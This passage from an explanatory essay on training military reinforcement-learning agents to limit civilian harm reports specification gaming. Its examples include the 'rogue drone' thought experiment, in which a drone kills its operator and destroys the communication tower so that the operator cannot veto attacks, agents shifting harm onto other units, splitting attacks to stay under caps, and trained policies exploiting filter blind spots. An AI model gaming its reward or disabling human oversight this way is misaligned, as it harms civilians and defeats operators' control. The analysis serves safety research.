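The third possibility is that somebody else causes the harm. If the reward penalises the agent only for its own shots, the agent could drive fighters towards a friendly unit that follows fixed rules and let that unit fire into the crowd. It would collect the mission value without a penalty for the casualties. The StarCraft agents that left the battle to the game's AI did something similar, although they were avoiding a difficult task rather than a penalty. Similarly, if the enemy shells a neighbourhood whenever the agent enters it, an agent penalised only for its own shots has no reason to take another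 route.

A designer could penalise the agent for any harm that would not have occurred if it had held fire, whoever caused it. But this penalises the agent for the enemy's crimes, and an opponent that also learns could then stop every advance by threatening residents. One compromise is to penalise the agent for harm from enemy responses it could have foreseen, but less heavily than for harm from its own shots. This adds a second weight to the reward, which someone must also justify.

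Widening the count helps in all these cases, though the agent may learn to exploit the limits of the wider count too. The score alone may not reveal this, as with the Army's simulated vehicles that crossed impassable terrain, so somebody has to watch what the agent does, especially in its highest-scoring episodes.

### The "rogue drone" story

The best-known example of specification gaming in a military AI is a simulated test that never took place. It comes from a talk that Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, gave at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was A "Thought Experiment"* reproduces the Society's report of his remarks. In that report, an AI-controlled drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and a human operator gave the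 final approval for each attack.

According to that account, the drone earned points for destroying missile sites, and it killed its operator because the operator sometimes told it not to attack. The trainers then penalised killing the operator, so the drone destroyed the communication tower that the operator used to call off attacks.

The story spread widely, and by 2 June Hamilton had told the Society that he "mis-spoke". He said that the simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military, that the Air Force had never run it, and that it would not need to "to realize that this is a plausible outcome". An Air Force spokesperson also denied that any such simulation had taken place. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* (2023) found no evidence that the incident occurred as Hamilton first described it, but could not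 check every simulation that the Air Force or its partners might have run. It also could not establish who came up with the thought experiment.

The story does illustrate how a penalty can fail. If the operator refuses three attacks worth 10 points each, the drone gains 30 points by getting rid of the operator, and a penalty of 20 is too small to prevent it. A penalty of 50 would protect the operator but not the tower, because destroying the tower still carries no penalty. A trainer who adds a penalty each time something goes wrong can just move the damage from one unprotected thing to the next.

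*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) distinguishes between gaming a badly written reward and tampering with the process that computes it. Hamilton's drone would be an example of gaming, since it earned points by destroying missile sites and the operator only controlled permission to attack. If the operator had also awarded the points, attacking the operator could have been tampering.

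But a thought experiment can't show whether or how often real agents would behave this way, because it has no trained policy, reward table or count of episodes to examine. The outcome also depends on assumptions that a designer could change. The simulator must include the operator and the tower as things the drone can destroy, and the drone must attack them often enough during training to learn that doing so increases its reward. The drone must also be able to attack without approval once contact is lost, since otherwise destroying the tower would earn it no reward.

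The War Zone raised a similar question before the correction, asking how the drone could attack the operator if it needed human approval to fire. It also asked why the designers would deduct points for attacks on friendly forces instead of making them impossible.

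## Constraints, risk limits and action filters

A large enough gain can always outweigh a penalty for harm. A designer who wants a firmer rule can set a limit on harm or block the agent from taking some actions.

### A limit instead of a price

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps mission value and harm as two separate numbers. The agent maximises its average mission value V while its average harm H stays at or below a limit d:

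maximise E[V] subject to E[H] ≤ d

Here E is the average over many missions. A limit on this average is the most widely used kind, according to *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026). Researchers have also studied limits on the probability of a given harm, on the worst possible episode and on every step.

In the earlier example of the street with the fighters' house, acting now is worth 8 points and causes 0.3 expected casualties, waiting is worth 5.4 points and causes 0.05, and holding fire is worth 0 points and causes none. The limit in this example is 0.1 casualties per mission.

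This limit means one casualty in ten missions on average, which an outsider can understand. Unlike the weight λ in a penalty, it keeps its meaning if a programmer doubles every mission value.

Someone still has to choose the numerical limit. In *HASARD*, Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) describe a set of training tasks built on the video game Doom, including one where the agent must hit distant targets without harming neutral bystanders. They set the default limits by experiment, so that the tasks would be hard but leave some margin for error. This is a sensible way to set limits for comparing algorithms, but it would not justify a limit on real casualties.

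### How the Lagrangian method sets the price

A common way to train under such a limit is the Lagrangian method, named after the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange. It uses a penalty, but it adjusts the weight λ during training instead of fixing it beforehand. The algorithm runs a batch of missions with the current policy and measures the average harm, H̄. It then changes the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(H̄ − d))

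The algorithm raises the penalty for harm when harm is above the limit and lowers it when harm is below the limit, though never below zero. It then improves the policy using the new penalty and runs the next batch. *SafeDojo* (2026) applies this rule to a robot arm that must avoid collisions, with 16 simulated attempts per batch.

In the street example, suppose the step size η is 10 and the agent fully adapts to each new value of λ. Training starts at λ = 0, so the agent acts now. Harm averages 0.3, which is 0.2 above the limit, so λ rises by 10 × 0.2 = 2. It keeps rising by 2 per round until it reaches 12, where waiting scores better. Harm then drops to 0.05, which is 0.05 below the limit, so λ falls by 0.5 per round. At 10, the agent goes back to acting now, and λ rises to 12 again.

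In each cycle of five rounds, the agent chooses to act now once and to wait four times, so harm averages exactly 0.1. But the final policy depends on when training stops. It may always wait, which causes half the permitted harm, or always act now, which causes three times the permitted harm.

Real policies change more gradually, but the swings are a known problem. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) found that the swings cause agents to break the limit during training. The ordinary rule responds only to the excess harm that has built up over past rounds. Stooke and colleagues added a response to the current excess and to how fast it is changing, which damps the swings. This version kept to the limits more consistently than the ordinary one in the HASARD tasks, but researchers are still trying to reduce the swings, as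 in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026).

A single penalty weight for harm may also be too crude, because harm is easier to avoid in some situations than in others. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a neural network to set a separate weight for each situation, and reports that using a network worsens the oscillation unless the algorithm corrects for it.

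Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, avoided the problem by fixing the penalty weight for each task. In one run with an adjustable weight, a simulated walking robot scored 2,715 during training, but its final policy scored −628. Three runs with a fixed weight averaged 2,656. One bad run is weak evidence against adjustable penalty weights, and fixing the weight turns the constraint back into an ordinary penalty. Tetteh and Fleming also point out that the Lagrangian method doesn't guarantee that a neural network will meet even the average limit. A trainer therefore has to measure the harm that the finished policy causes.

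Another weakness of the method is that the penalty for harm falls to zero when harm is well below the limit, so the agent has no incentive to reduce it further. As with a fixed cap, the agent would not look for the less harmful of two equally useful attacks. A designer can correct this by setting a minimum penalty above zero, so that reducing harm always increases the agent's reward.

### A policy that draws lots

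With average harm limited to 0.1, the best policy for the street is to act now in 20% of missions and wait in the other 80%. Average harm is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.1, and average mission value is 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 5.4 = 5.92. Always waiting would reduce average harm to 0.05, half the limit, but would also reduce average mission value to 5.4.

The limit implies a penalty of 10.4 points per casualty, the value of λ at which acting now and waiting score the same. Raising the limit from 0.10 to 0.11 would therefore add 0.104 points of mission value. At a limit of 0.06 the penalty is still 10.4, but at 0.04 the agent has to hold fire in some missions and the penalty jumps to 108. A trainer who picks 0.04 over 0.06 because it sounds slightly safer is therefore weighting each casualty about ten times as heavily.

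The best policy may need a lottery in other problems too. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011) cites a proof that, with a single limit on an average and a fixed starting point, at least one best policy randomises in no more than one situation, and there it chooses between only two actions.

Choosing at random in that one situation is hard to defend if the choice is whether to attack. The residents of one street may face six times the expected harm of those on an identical street because of a random draw. Proportionality applies to each attack separately, but the random draw only limits the average harm across all of them. If 0.3 expected casualties are excessive for an advantage of 8 points, then one attack in five is unlawful, and the other four do not make up for it. If 0.3 is not excessive, proportionality did not require the agent to wait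 in the other four missions.

A similar objection arises in medicine. *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that assigning treatments to patients by probability is "often neither legally permissible nor ethically acceptable". Doctors do randomise treatments in clinical trials, but with the patients' consent and because they don't know which treatment is better. The combat agent knows which option is more dangerous, and the residents haven't consented.

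Randomness has a legitimate military use, because an opponent that learns can exploit a predictable route. But the agent can limit its random choices to options with about the same expected harm, which keeps it unpredictable without exposing some residents to more danger than others.

A designer can also forbid random choices. In the street, the best remaining policy is always to wait, which lowers the score by 0.52 points. In larger problems, the best policy without random choices is much harder to find. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, explains that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. The agent can take a risky decision only if its other decisions leave enough of the permitted harm unused. McMahan's algorithm finds a policy close to the best one in a manageable time, but it requires a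 finite list of situations and actions, and a city has far too many to list.

A stricter limit removes the reason for the lottery. It requires expected harm to stay within the limit from every point in the mission onwards, whatever has happened so far. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) proves that every option in a lottery must then meet the limit on its own, so the agent can take the best one. In the street example, acting now has an expected harm of 0.3, which exceeds the limit, so the agent waits.

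Even without a random draw, an average limit lets safe missions offset risky ones. Suppose half of the training missions take place in empty streets and harm nobody. The limit of 0.1 then permits an average of 0.2 across the missions in inhabited streets, so the agent can act now in 60% of those. If two-thirds of the missions take place in empty streets, it can act now in all the others. A trainer could effectively loosen the limit, deliberately or not, just by adding safe missions.

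### What an average hides

Suppose one policy harms one person in 10% of missions, and another harms ten people in 1% of missions. Both average 0.1 casualties per mission, so both meet the limit, but a commander would probably still want to know which one was in use.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average harm in the worst share α of missions, can distinguish between them. To estimate it from a test of n missions, the trainer sorts the results by harm and averages the worst α × n.

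| | One person in 10% of missions | Ten people in 1% of missions |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all missions | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Average over the worst 10% | 1 | 1 |
| Average over the worst 5% | 1 | 2 |
| Average over the worst 1% | 1 | 10 |

CVaR distinguishes the two policies only if α is small enough. Over the worst 10% of missions, both policies get the same score, because the second policy's rare disasters are averaged with nine times as many harmless missions. So a claim that a system "meets a CVaR limit" means little without the value of α.

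Papers also define α in opposite ways, which can mislead readers. Tetteh and Fleming use it for the share of bad episodes, so 0.1 means the worst 10%. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) uses 0.9 for the worst 10%. Some formulas give the wrong answer when most missions harm nobody. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) averages all outcomes at or above a cut-off, which works when outcomes vary smoothly. But for the policy that harms ten people in 1% of missions, the cut-off for the worst 10% is zero casualties. Every mission is at or above that, so the formula would return the average over all missions, 0.1 casualties, instead of 1.

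Training under a risk limit can use the same rule for updating the penalty weight as training under an average limit. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) replaces average harm in that rule with CVaR, the average harm over the worst fraction of missions. CVaR is never lower than average harm, so the penalty weight rises faster or falls more slowly than it would under an average limit of the same size.

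Limiting the average harm over the worst 10% of missions doesn't always make the agent more careful. Suppose the danger is that ten people are hit at once, with a probability of 3% if the agent acts now and 0.5% if it waits. Since this happens in fewer than 10% of missions, the average number of people hit over the worst 10% is ten times the overall average. A limit of 1 on the worst 10% is then the same as a limit of 0.1 on the overall average, and the best policy is the same lottery between acting now and waiting as before. To rule it out, the designer would need a tighter limit or one that applies to each mission separately.

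A smaller α leaves fewer missions from which to estimate CVaR. In a test of 100 missions, the worst 1% is a single mission. If a policy harms ten people in 1% of missions, there is a 37% chance that the test will contain no such mission and report a CVaR of zero. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) finds that CVaR estimates break down in this way when violations are rare. It proposes a more stable estimate, but claims that stability for tasks where costs are frequent, and civilian casualties should be rare. *BCPPO* (2026) notes that rare events also leave little data during training for estimating the cost of some actions.

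Meeting a risk limit can also require giving up the mission. Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard methods on simulated robots that had to navigate around hazards, and harm in the worst 10% of episodes averaged 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit. When they tried stronger constraints, including some that used CVaR directly, the robots stopped making much progress on their tasks before their worst episodes came within the limit. But in several tasks where robots had to run without exceeding a speed limit, constraints could control the worst episodes with little loss of performance.

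Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the difference depends on how often an episode can be both safe and successful. If there is a reliable way to achieve both, a limit can steer the agent towards it. Otherwise the agent can only reduce harm by doing less. This explanation is tentative because their two groups of tasks differ in many other ways. If it is right, a trainer who tightens a limit and sees mission success collapse should check whether the agent lacks a useful action, such as a different approach or a way to warn residents, before concluding that the limit is too strict.

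### Limits on single actions

A limit on each action avoids the lottery because every action has to meet the limit by itself. With a cap of 0.1 expected casualties per attack, acting now is not allowed because it would cause 0.3 expected casualties, while waiting is allowed because it would cause 0.05.

Small risks still add up over a mission. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, prove that if each step may carry a risk of up to p, the risk over n steps can be as high as

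1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the designer allows a 1% risk of harm at each step, the risk of at least one harm over a hundred independent steps is about 63%. Keeping the risk for the whole mission below 1% would require a limit of about 0.01% per step, and an estimate of harm in a crowded street is unlikely to be that precise.

The agent can also learn to split an attack into smaller ones. An attack with an expected harm of 0.3 would exceed the cap, but four at 0.075 each would pass. A designer could count all attacks on the same target as one, or give the agent a running account of the harm it has caused and how much more the limit allows. Tetteh and Fleming tested an account that starts at 1 and falls in proportion to the harm. Once it drops below zero, a penalty replaces the reward. In their navigation tasks, this account failed along with the other constraints.

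Under a limit on cumulative harm, an agent that has harmed nobody by the afternoon may cause more harm during the rest of the day than one that harmed people in the morning. The residents of the next street are owed the same protection in both cases, which requires a limit that does not depend on how much harm the agent has already caused.

### Filters that remove actions

An action filter, or shield, removes forbidden actions before the policy chooses. Suppose the policy has a 50% probability of attacking now, 30% of waiting and 20% of holding fire. If the filter removes attacking now, the probabilities of waiting and holding fire rise proportionally to 60% and 40%. A filter that removes attacks on civilians would therefore protect them, however likely the policy was to choose those attacks.

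In 2007 the roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an early filter for weapons, which he called an "ethical governor" after the device that limits the speed of a steam engine. It would sit between the part of a robot that proposes an action and the part that carries it out. Programmers would write the laws of war into it as prohibitions and the mission's orders as obligations. The robot could use lethal force only if an obligation required it and no prohibition ruled it out, and the governor would also weigh the expected harm to civilians. Arkin's design used handwritten rules and no reinforcement learning, but a filter of this kind can also check the actions that a learned policy proposes.

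The governor forbids by default, so if its programmers forget a situation, the robot holds fire because no obligation covers it. A filter that only lists forbidden actions permits whatever its designers forgot to list, such as an attack on the communication tower in the "rogue drone" story.

A designer also has to decide whether to run the filter during training. Without it, the policy may come to rely almost entirely on an action that the filter later removes, with little training on the alternatives. If the filter is active, training never includes the effects of the actions it removes, so nothing in the policy would prevent those actions if the filter failed. Adding a penalty for blocked attempts, as Mukherji and colleagues did, trains the policy itself to avoid them.

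Acharya, Goyette and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion*, simulated four robots defending an area against intruders such as hostile drones. Every few seconds, a large language model that had not been trained for the task gave each robot one of four roles: defend, scout, capture or neutralise. A controller worked out how the robot should move, and a filter changed that movement only as much as needed to keep the robots a safe distance apart.

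The planner's choice of role also changes the filter. A robot assigned to capture an intruder must keep its distance, but one assigned to neutralise it is exempt from that rule so that it can ram the intruder. This is reasonable when the intruder is hostile, but it lets the planner switch off a safety rule by assigning a role. The remaining rules are soft, meaning the filter can break them and incur a penalty. This keeps the calculation solvable when the rules conflict, but it means that none of them is an absolute prohibition.

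In a second experiment, some contacts were birds or civilian drones, and the planner had to identify them from pictures. One model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sent robots after civilian drones 134 times in 80 games. The filter could not prevent this because its rules covered only distances, not what the contact was. The simulation is deliberately simple, and Acharya and colleagues do not claim that it represents real operations, but the design flaw would matter in any simulation. If the planner both identifies the target and decides which rules apply, one mistake defeats both layers. A safer design would keep the rule on civilians inside the filter, where no role can remove it, and have the filter identify the target separately.

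### What a filter can guarantee

The bound that Scarbro and colleagues prove for accumulated risk holds for any policy, including one that has learned to seek out danger. But it requires the agent to start in a safe state, know its true situation at every step, and never reach a state where the filter allows no action. The filter must also have a correct model of what each action leads to.

Scarbro and colleagues worked with aircraft that steer themselves along taxiways, where a stuck system can stop and hand control to a person. In a city, a vehicle that stops because every movement might endanger someone may block the only way out of a market. Designers can measure how often an agent gets stuck in simulation, and can require the filter to look further ahead so that the agent avoids situations with no permitted action.

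Knowing the true situation is the hardest condition to meet. Scarbro and colleagues relax it with conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of possible answers instead of a single one. The designer compares the perception system's outputs with known answers, then makes the sets large enough to contain the truth with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The filter allows an action only if it is safe for every possibility in the set. If the people behind a door might be fighters or a family, the filter blocks an attack even if it would be lawful against fighters. This is close to the legal rule that people must be presumed civilians in case of doubt.

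The guarantee is weaker than the one for perfect perception because it covers only one step at a time and assumes perfect perception afterwards. The 95% also applies only to situations like those used to set it, and a neighbourhood after a month of shelling may be very different. An opponent can increase the difference by dressing or moving in ways the perception system handles badly.

The 95% is also an average, so it can hide errors in the cases that matter most. Suppose one person in ten is carrying a tool that resembles a weapon. If the set contains the truth for only 60% of them but for 99% of everyone else, it still contains the truth for about 95% of people overall. A trainer should therefore check the figure separately for groups that are easy to mistake for fighters.

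Training can also make a filter's mistakes more frequent. Suppose the filter wrongly clears a certain kind of attack only when the agent views the target from a low angle at dusk. Attacks that pass the filter earn points, so the policy learns to approach from low angles at dusk, even with no information about why this works. A filter that makes few mistakes against a random policy could then make many against a trained one. It would help to give the filter its own sensors and to measure its error rate again after training, in the situations the trained policy creates.

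Filters also differ in how much information about the world they require. *SafeDojo* criticises control barrier functions, a common type of filter that keeps a robot out of forbidden regions, for requiring precise geometry and camera calibration. That is feasible for a robot arm at a workbench, but in a damaged street with smoke, rubble and people behind walls, a filter may have to rely on a rough map and either block large areas or miss some of the people in them.

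### Four methods compared

| | Promises | Needs to know | Fails when | Closest legal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | The agent gives up some mission value to avoid harm | The exchange rate between mission value and harm | A large gain outweighs the harm, or the harm is not counted | Proportionality, with the exchange rate fixed in advance |
| Average limit | Average harm over all missions stays below a set number | Average harm over a realistic mix of missions | Careful missions pay for risky ones, or the price oscillates | None, because the law judges each attack separately |
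| Risk limit | Average harm in the worst missions stays below a set number | How often rare disasters happen | The data contain too few disasters, or α is too large to reveal them | None directly, though a higher risk to civilians calls for more precautions |
| Action filter | The agent never carries out a forbidden action | What the target is and what each action will do | Perception is wrong, a rule is missing, or no action is left | Distinction, and the duty to cancel an attack that proves unlawful |

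The promises in the table assume that training succeeds and that the simulator's harm count is right.

A designer can combine these methods in an order suggested by the law. A filter would first remove attacks on anyone who might be a civilian, because no military advantage can justify them. A cap on expected harm would then send any remaining attack that exceeds it to a commander, who can judge whether the advantage justifies the attack. For the rest, a penalty on harm with a minimum weight would lead the agent to choose the less harmful of two equally useful options. A risk limit would work best as a check on the finished policy, since it describes results over many missions and can't establish whether any one attack is lawful.

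Each layer adds a number that somebody must justify: the permitted doubt about a person's identity, the cap, the penalty and the share of worst missions. The layers can also combine to leave the agent with no permitted action, for example when the filter blocks everything except asking the commander and the commander is out of contact. The agent therefore needs at least one action that is always permitted. Holding fire is the obvious choice, but the designer should check in simulation how this affects people nearby.

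## Experiments in which agents learn to spare bystanders

Penalties, limits and filters are useful only if agents trained with them cause less harm and can still complete their tasks. Tomilin and colleagues tested several of these methods in their Doom-based HASARD tasks. In one task, Collateral Damage, an agent has to hit enemies without killing neutral bystanders.

Researchers had already measured this kind of side effect in simpler games. In Wainwright and Eckersley's SafeLife (2019), agents earned points for building or clearing patterns on a grid, while a separate score measured damage to patterns unrelated to the task. MACHIAVELLI, by Pan, Chan and colleagues (2023), used 134 text adventures with labels for harmful choices. Agents trained only to score points behaved more harmfully, and steering them away from harm lowered their scores somewhat. Unlike either of these benchmarks, HASARD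 requires agents to aim and to recognise people in images.

### The Collateral Damage task

The agent stands still on one side of the map, while enemies and neutrals move about on the other. It can turn left, turn right or fire. Its projectiles fly slowly and explode over a wide area, so it has to predict where everyone will be when a shot lands. Even a direct hit on an enemy can kill a neutral nearby. The agent sees only a 160 × 120 pixel image of the game, covering 90 degrees of its surroundings. An episode lasts one minute.

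Each enemy killed earns 1 point, and each neutral killed adds 1 to the cost. A neutral who is injured but survives adds nothing. The game immediately replaces anyone who dies.

The task has three levels of difficulty. From Level 1 to Level 3, the number of enemies falls from four to two and their speed doubles. The number of neutrals rises from four to six, and each has a third of the health it had at Level 1. Everyone is also further from the agent. These changes make safe shots rarer and harder to aim.

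*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) sets a limit of five dead neutrals per episode on average. That many deaths in a minute of real fighting would be appalling, but the limit is strict for this game.

### What six methods achieved

Tomilin and colleagues trained agents with six methods, for 500 million steps per run. PPO does not use the cost. PPOCost subtracts one point per dead neutral. PPOLag uses the Lagrangian method, and PPOPID uses the version that Stooke and colleagues developed to damp its swings. With PPOSauté, the agent observes how much of the permitted harm is left, and P3O penalises harm above the limit. Each cell gives the average number of enemies eliminated per episode, followed by the average number of neutrals killed.

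| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 78.61 / 41.06 | 53.58 / 61.13 | 34.86 / 84.44 |
| PPOCost | 68.71 / 24.04 | 21.86 / 8.19 | 3.93 / 1.35 (within limit) |
| PPOLag | 29.09 / 5.61 | 18.87 / 5.61 | 12.22 / 5.29 |
| PPOSauté | 26.08 / 7.09 | 6.37 / 3.21 (within limit) | 2.74 / 2.76 (within limit) |
| PPOPID | 43.27 / 5.03 | 27.23 / 5.12 | 14.51 / 4.97 (within limit) |
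| P3O | 46.52 / 5.97 | 27.41 / 5.12 | 13.57 / 4.12 (within limit) |

No method stayed within the limit at Level 1, and only PPOSauté did at Level 2, where it eliminated about an eighth as many enemies as PPO. Four methods stayed within it at Level 3. Tomilin and colleagues describe PPOPID as consistently meeting the limits across HASARD, but in this task it exceeded them by up to 2.4%. The excess is small, but a limit on deaths should not be treated as an approximate target, and an agent that averages 5.03 will exceed five in many episodes.

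The PPO agent, whose score left out bystanders, killed about one neutral for every two enemies at Level 1. At Level 3 it killed 2.4 neutrals for every enemy, because it kept firing as the targets became harder to hit and the crowd around them grew.

PPOPID killed 88% fewer neutrals than PPO at Level 1 and 94% fewer at Level 3, but it also eliminated 45% and 58% fewer enemies. As difficulty increased, the number of neutrals it killed per enemy eliminated rose from 0.12 to 0.34. A limit on neutral deaths per episode doesn't prevent this increase, because an agent can stay within the limit by taking fewer but riskier shots.

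PPOCost's results at the harder levels reflect a failure of training as well as a different compromise. If each dead neutral subtracts one point, PPOCost scored 21.86 − 8.19 = 13.67 at Level 2. PPOPID's agents would have scored 22.11 by the same measure, although they weren't trained to maximise it. So better policies were available, and PPOCost's training did not produce them.

The differences between runs suggest that PPOCost's low average harm at Level 3 came mostly from agents that had stopped fighting. Yu and colleagues report that PPOCost agents eliminated an average of 3.93 enemies at this level, with a standard deviation of 5.56. They count three archived runs per method, while Tomilin and colleagues report five. With three runs, those figures fit one in which the agent eliminated about twelve enemies and two in which it eliminated almost none.

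An average over so few runs can easily mislead. In *CRAX*, a later benchmark with simulated robots, Tomilin and colleagues found that the margin of error for a method's final score was about 40% of the average with three runs and 22% with five.

### The price of sparing a bystander

Tomilin and colleagues also trained PPOCost at Level 1 with four different penalties per dead neutral. The results show how much mission success the agent gives up for each neutral death it avoids, but the published rewards seem to contain an error. They report that the agent eliminated 109.61 enemies with a penalty of 0.1, far more than the 78.61 that PPO eliminated with no penalty.

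The penalty had already been subtracted from the recorded reward, so the researchers had to add it back to recover the number of enemies. They likely added one point per neutral regardless of the actual penalty, which would fit the figures. Undoing this also corrects the reward for Precipice Plunge, a HASARD task about climbing down into a cave, from an implausible 609.65 to 242.1, just under PPO's 243.42.

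With that correction, the results for Collateral Damage are as follows. The last column compares each row with the one above it.

| Penalty per dead neutral | Enemies eliminated (corrected) | Neutrals killed | Enemies given up per neutral spared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 72.4 | 41.3 | |
| 0.5 | 70.1 | 33.2 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 64.8 | 24.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 39.0 | 8.6 | 1.6 |

As the agent becomes more careful, it gives up more enemies for each neutral it saves. Raising the penalty from 0.1 to 0.5 saved eight neutrals and gave up little more than two enemies, probably because some shots were unlikely to hit an enemy anyway. Raising it from 1 to 2 saved sixteen neutrals but gave up 26 enemies. In each case, the number of enemies given up per neutral saved lies between the two penalties, as one would expect from an agent that passes up a shot when the expected penalty exceeds the expected gain.

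None of the four penalties reduced deaths to five. A higher penalty might, but it could also stop the agent from acting at all. In Remedy Rush, where the agent collects health items and must avoid harmful ones, a penalty of 2 reduced the reward to zero.

### When no harm is allowed

HASARD also has a strict version in which any violation ends the episode or triggers a severe in-game penalty. Tomilin and colleagues ran three of the six methods on this version at Level 1.

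| Method | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10.12 | 9.40 |
| PPOCost | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| PPOLag | 0.15 | 0.54 |

The strict version adds a large fixed cost for a violation, so the cost here is probably not a count of deaths. The fixed amount is 10 in another HASARD task. If it is the same here, PPO killed a neutral in about 94% of episodes and PPOLag in about 5%.

PPOCost and PPOLag mostly learned to do nothing, but they still fired now and then and sometimes killed a neutral, even though never firing would have met the limit exactly. An agent that loses everything at its first mistake gets very little practice at careful shooting, and these methods could not learn to do the task without harm, although Tomilin and colleagues designed every HASARD task so that an agent can always avoid the cost.

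Tomilin and colleagues suggest that future work lower the limit to zero in stages. They tested a related idea at the ordinary limit, training PPOPID for 100 million steps on each of three levels in turn and comparing it with an agent that spent all 300 million steps on Level 3. At Level 3, the staged agent eliminated 15.32 enemies and the other 11.46. Both narrowly exceeded the limit, with 5.22 and 5.29 dead neutrals respectively. Training on easier levels first improved the agent's aim but hardly changed the number of neutral deaths, because PPOPID steers towards the amount of harm the limit permits.

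### A newer method keeps within the limit

Yu and colleagues tested a new way to set the penalty, called PPO-SDLA, which can start penalising harm before the average reaches the limit. It met the limit at all three levels and eliminated more enemies than PPOPID.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPOPID | 43.27 / 5.03 | 27.23 / 5.12 | 14.51 / 4.97 |
| PPO-SDLA | 43.96 / 3.01 | 31.09 / 4.44 | 17.60 / 3.52 |
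| Human player | 42.33 / 4.11 | 17.34 / 3.10 | 16.40 / 4.99 |

At Level 1, the difference in enemies is about as large as the variation between runs, so the real gain is the drop in deaths. At Level 2, PPO-SDLA's lead of almost four enemies is much larger than that variation. The agents' results come from the end of training, so they don't measure how the finished policies would perform in a separate test.

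It is less clear how much of the drop in deaths comes from the new method. A designer who wants an average of three deaths could give PPOPID a limit of three. Yu and colleagues ran a comparable check on two simulated robots and found that a version with a fixed safety margin broke the limit more often during training than PPO-SDLA did. For one robot, the rates were 24.8% with the fixed margin and 6.7% with PPO-SDLA. The same check on Collateral Damage would be more informative.

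The human figures come from Tomilin and colleagues, who averaged ten episodes per task. PPO-SDLA eliminated more enemies than the human at every level, but it also killed more neutrals at Level 2. This doesn't make it a better judge of when to shoot, because the human had to react in real time to a fast game and probably didn't play as well as possible, whereas an agent can choose a precise action at every step.

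### What the task leaves out

In Collateral Damage, the agent can always avoid harm, so it never has to decide whether an advantage justifies a death. If a neutral is too close to an enemy, the agent can wait a moment or aim at another enemy, and at worst it loses a point or two. The task therefore tests careful timing and aiming. Even a perfect policy would learn nothing about proportionality, which requires weighing an advantage against the harm that may be necessary to gain it.

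It hardly tests distinction either. Enemies and neutrals are two different-looking creatures from the game, and each looks the same every time. An agent still has to learn the difference from the picture, but once it has, it faces no doubtful cases like the man with the ladder.

The neutrals also move slowly and at random. They don't run from explosions, hide or come back for a relative, and killing them doesn't change how anyone else behaves. The game replaces the dead at once, so a PPO agent could kill more than 84 neutrals in a minute at Level 3, although only six were present at any time.

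The controls are simple too. When Tomilin and colleagues gave a PPOLag agent nearly all of Doom's controls instead of a short list, the number of enemies it eliminated at Level 1 fell from 29.09 to 14.03. The agent still couldn't leave its spot, so most of the extra controls were useless and only made learning harder.

Learning from images is another obstacle. *CRAX* has no bystanders, but it lets researchers train the same robot on images or on direct measurements of its surroundings. In three tasks, Tomilin and colleagues found that agents learned something useful from images, but earned less reward and had more trouble staying within the safety limit than agents given direct measurements. In the other five, no method learned a meaningful policy from images, even when it could ignore safety. HASARD's agents did learn from images, but these were the simple, repetitive graphics of an old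 game.

### Precautions that no agent discovered

Another HASARD task, Detonator's Dilemma, gives the agent more ways to prevent harm. The agent can walk around a map full of explosive barrels and neutral creatures, and it earns a point for each barrel it detonates. The cost rises when neutral creatures die and, to a lesser extent, when the agent itself is injured. At Level 3, the agent can push a barrel to an empty spot before detonating it.

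None of the methods that Tomilin and colleagues tested learned to do this. Pushing a barrel brings no reward at first, and standing near one is dangerous, so the agents mostly kept away from them. The human player detonated 37.10 barrels at a cost of 4.08, compared with 20.49 at a cost of 4.87 for PPOPID and 20.82 at a cost of 3.87 for PPO-SDLA.

Both agents met the limit but missed a way to do more of the task without adding to the harm. This matters for the duty to take precautions, because a trainer who looked only at the measured harm would conclude that the agents had been careful enough. One remedy is to start some training episodes with a barrel already halfway to a safe place, so that the agent learns what pushing it achieves.

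Some neutrals carry better weapons, and the agent can kill them, take their weapons and detonate barrels faster. Each such killing adds 1 to the cost, the same as an accident. An agent with a limit of 5 could therefore kill some neutrals for their weapons and stay within the limit, much as the single score in the baker example allowed an attack on a civilian for military gain. Preventing this would require a filter that rules out deliberate attacks before the limit is applied.

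### Robots that learn not to break things

*OOPSIEVERSE* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) also tests whether a penalty can teach restraint, in this case to household robots. It adds object damage to two existing robot simulators. Every object starts with a health of 100 and loses health from excessive force or, in one of the simulators, from heat, cold or spilled liquid. A robot completes a task safely if it reaches the goal and every object's health stays above 95.

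Balaji and colleagues subtracted a penalty in proportion to the damage and compared the resulting policies with ones that had no information about damage.

| Task | How the robot learned | Safe completion without damage information | With damage penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place a plate | from scratch | almost 0% | over 80% |
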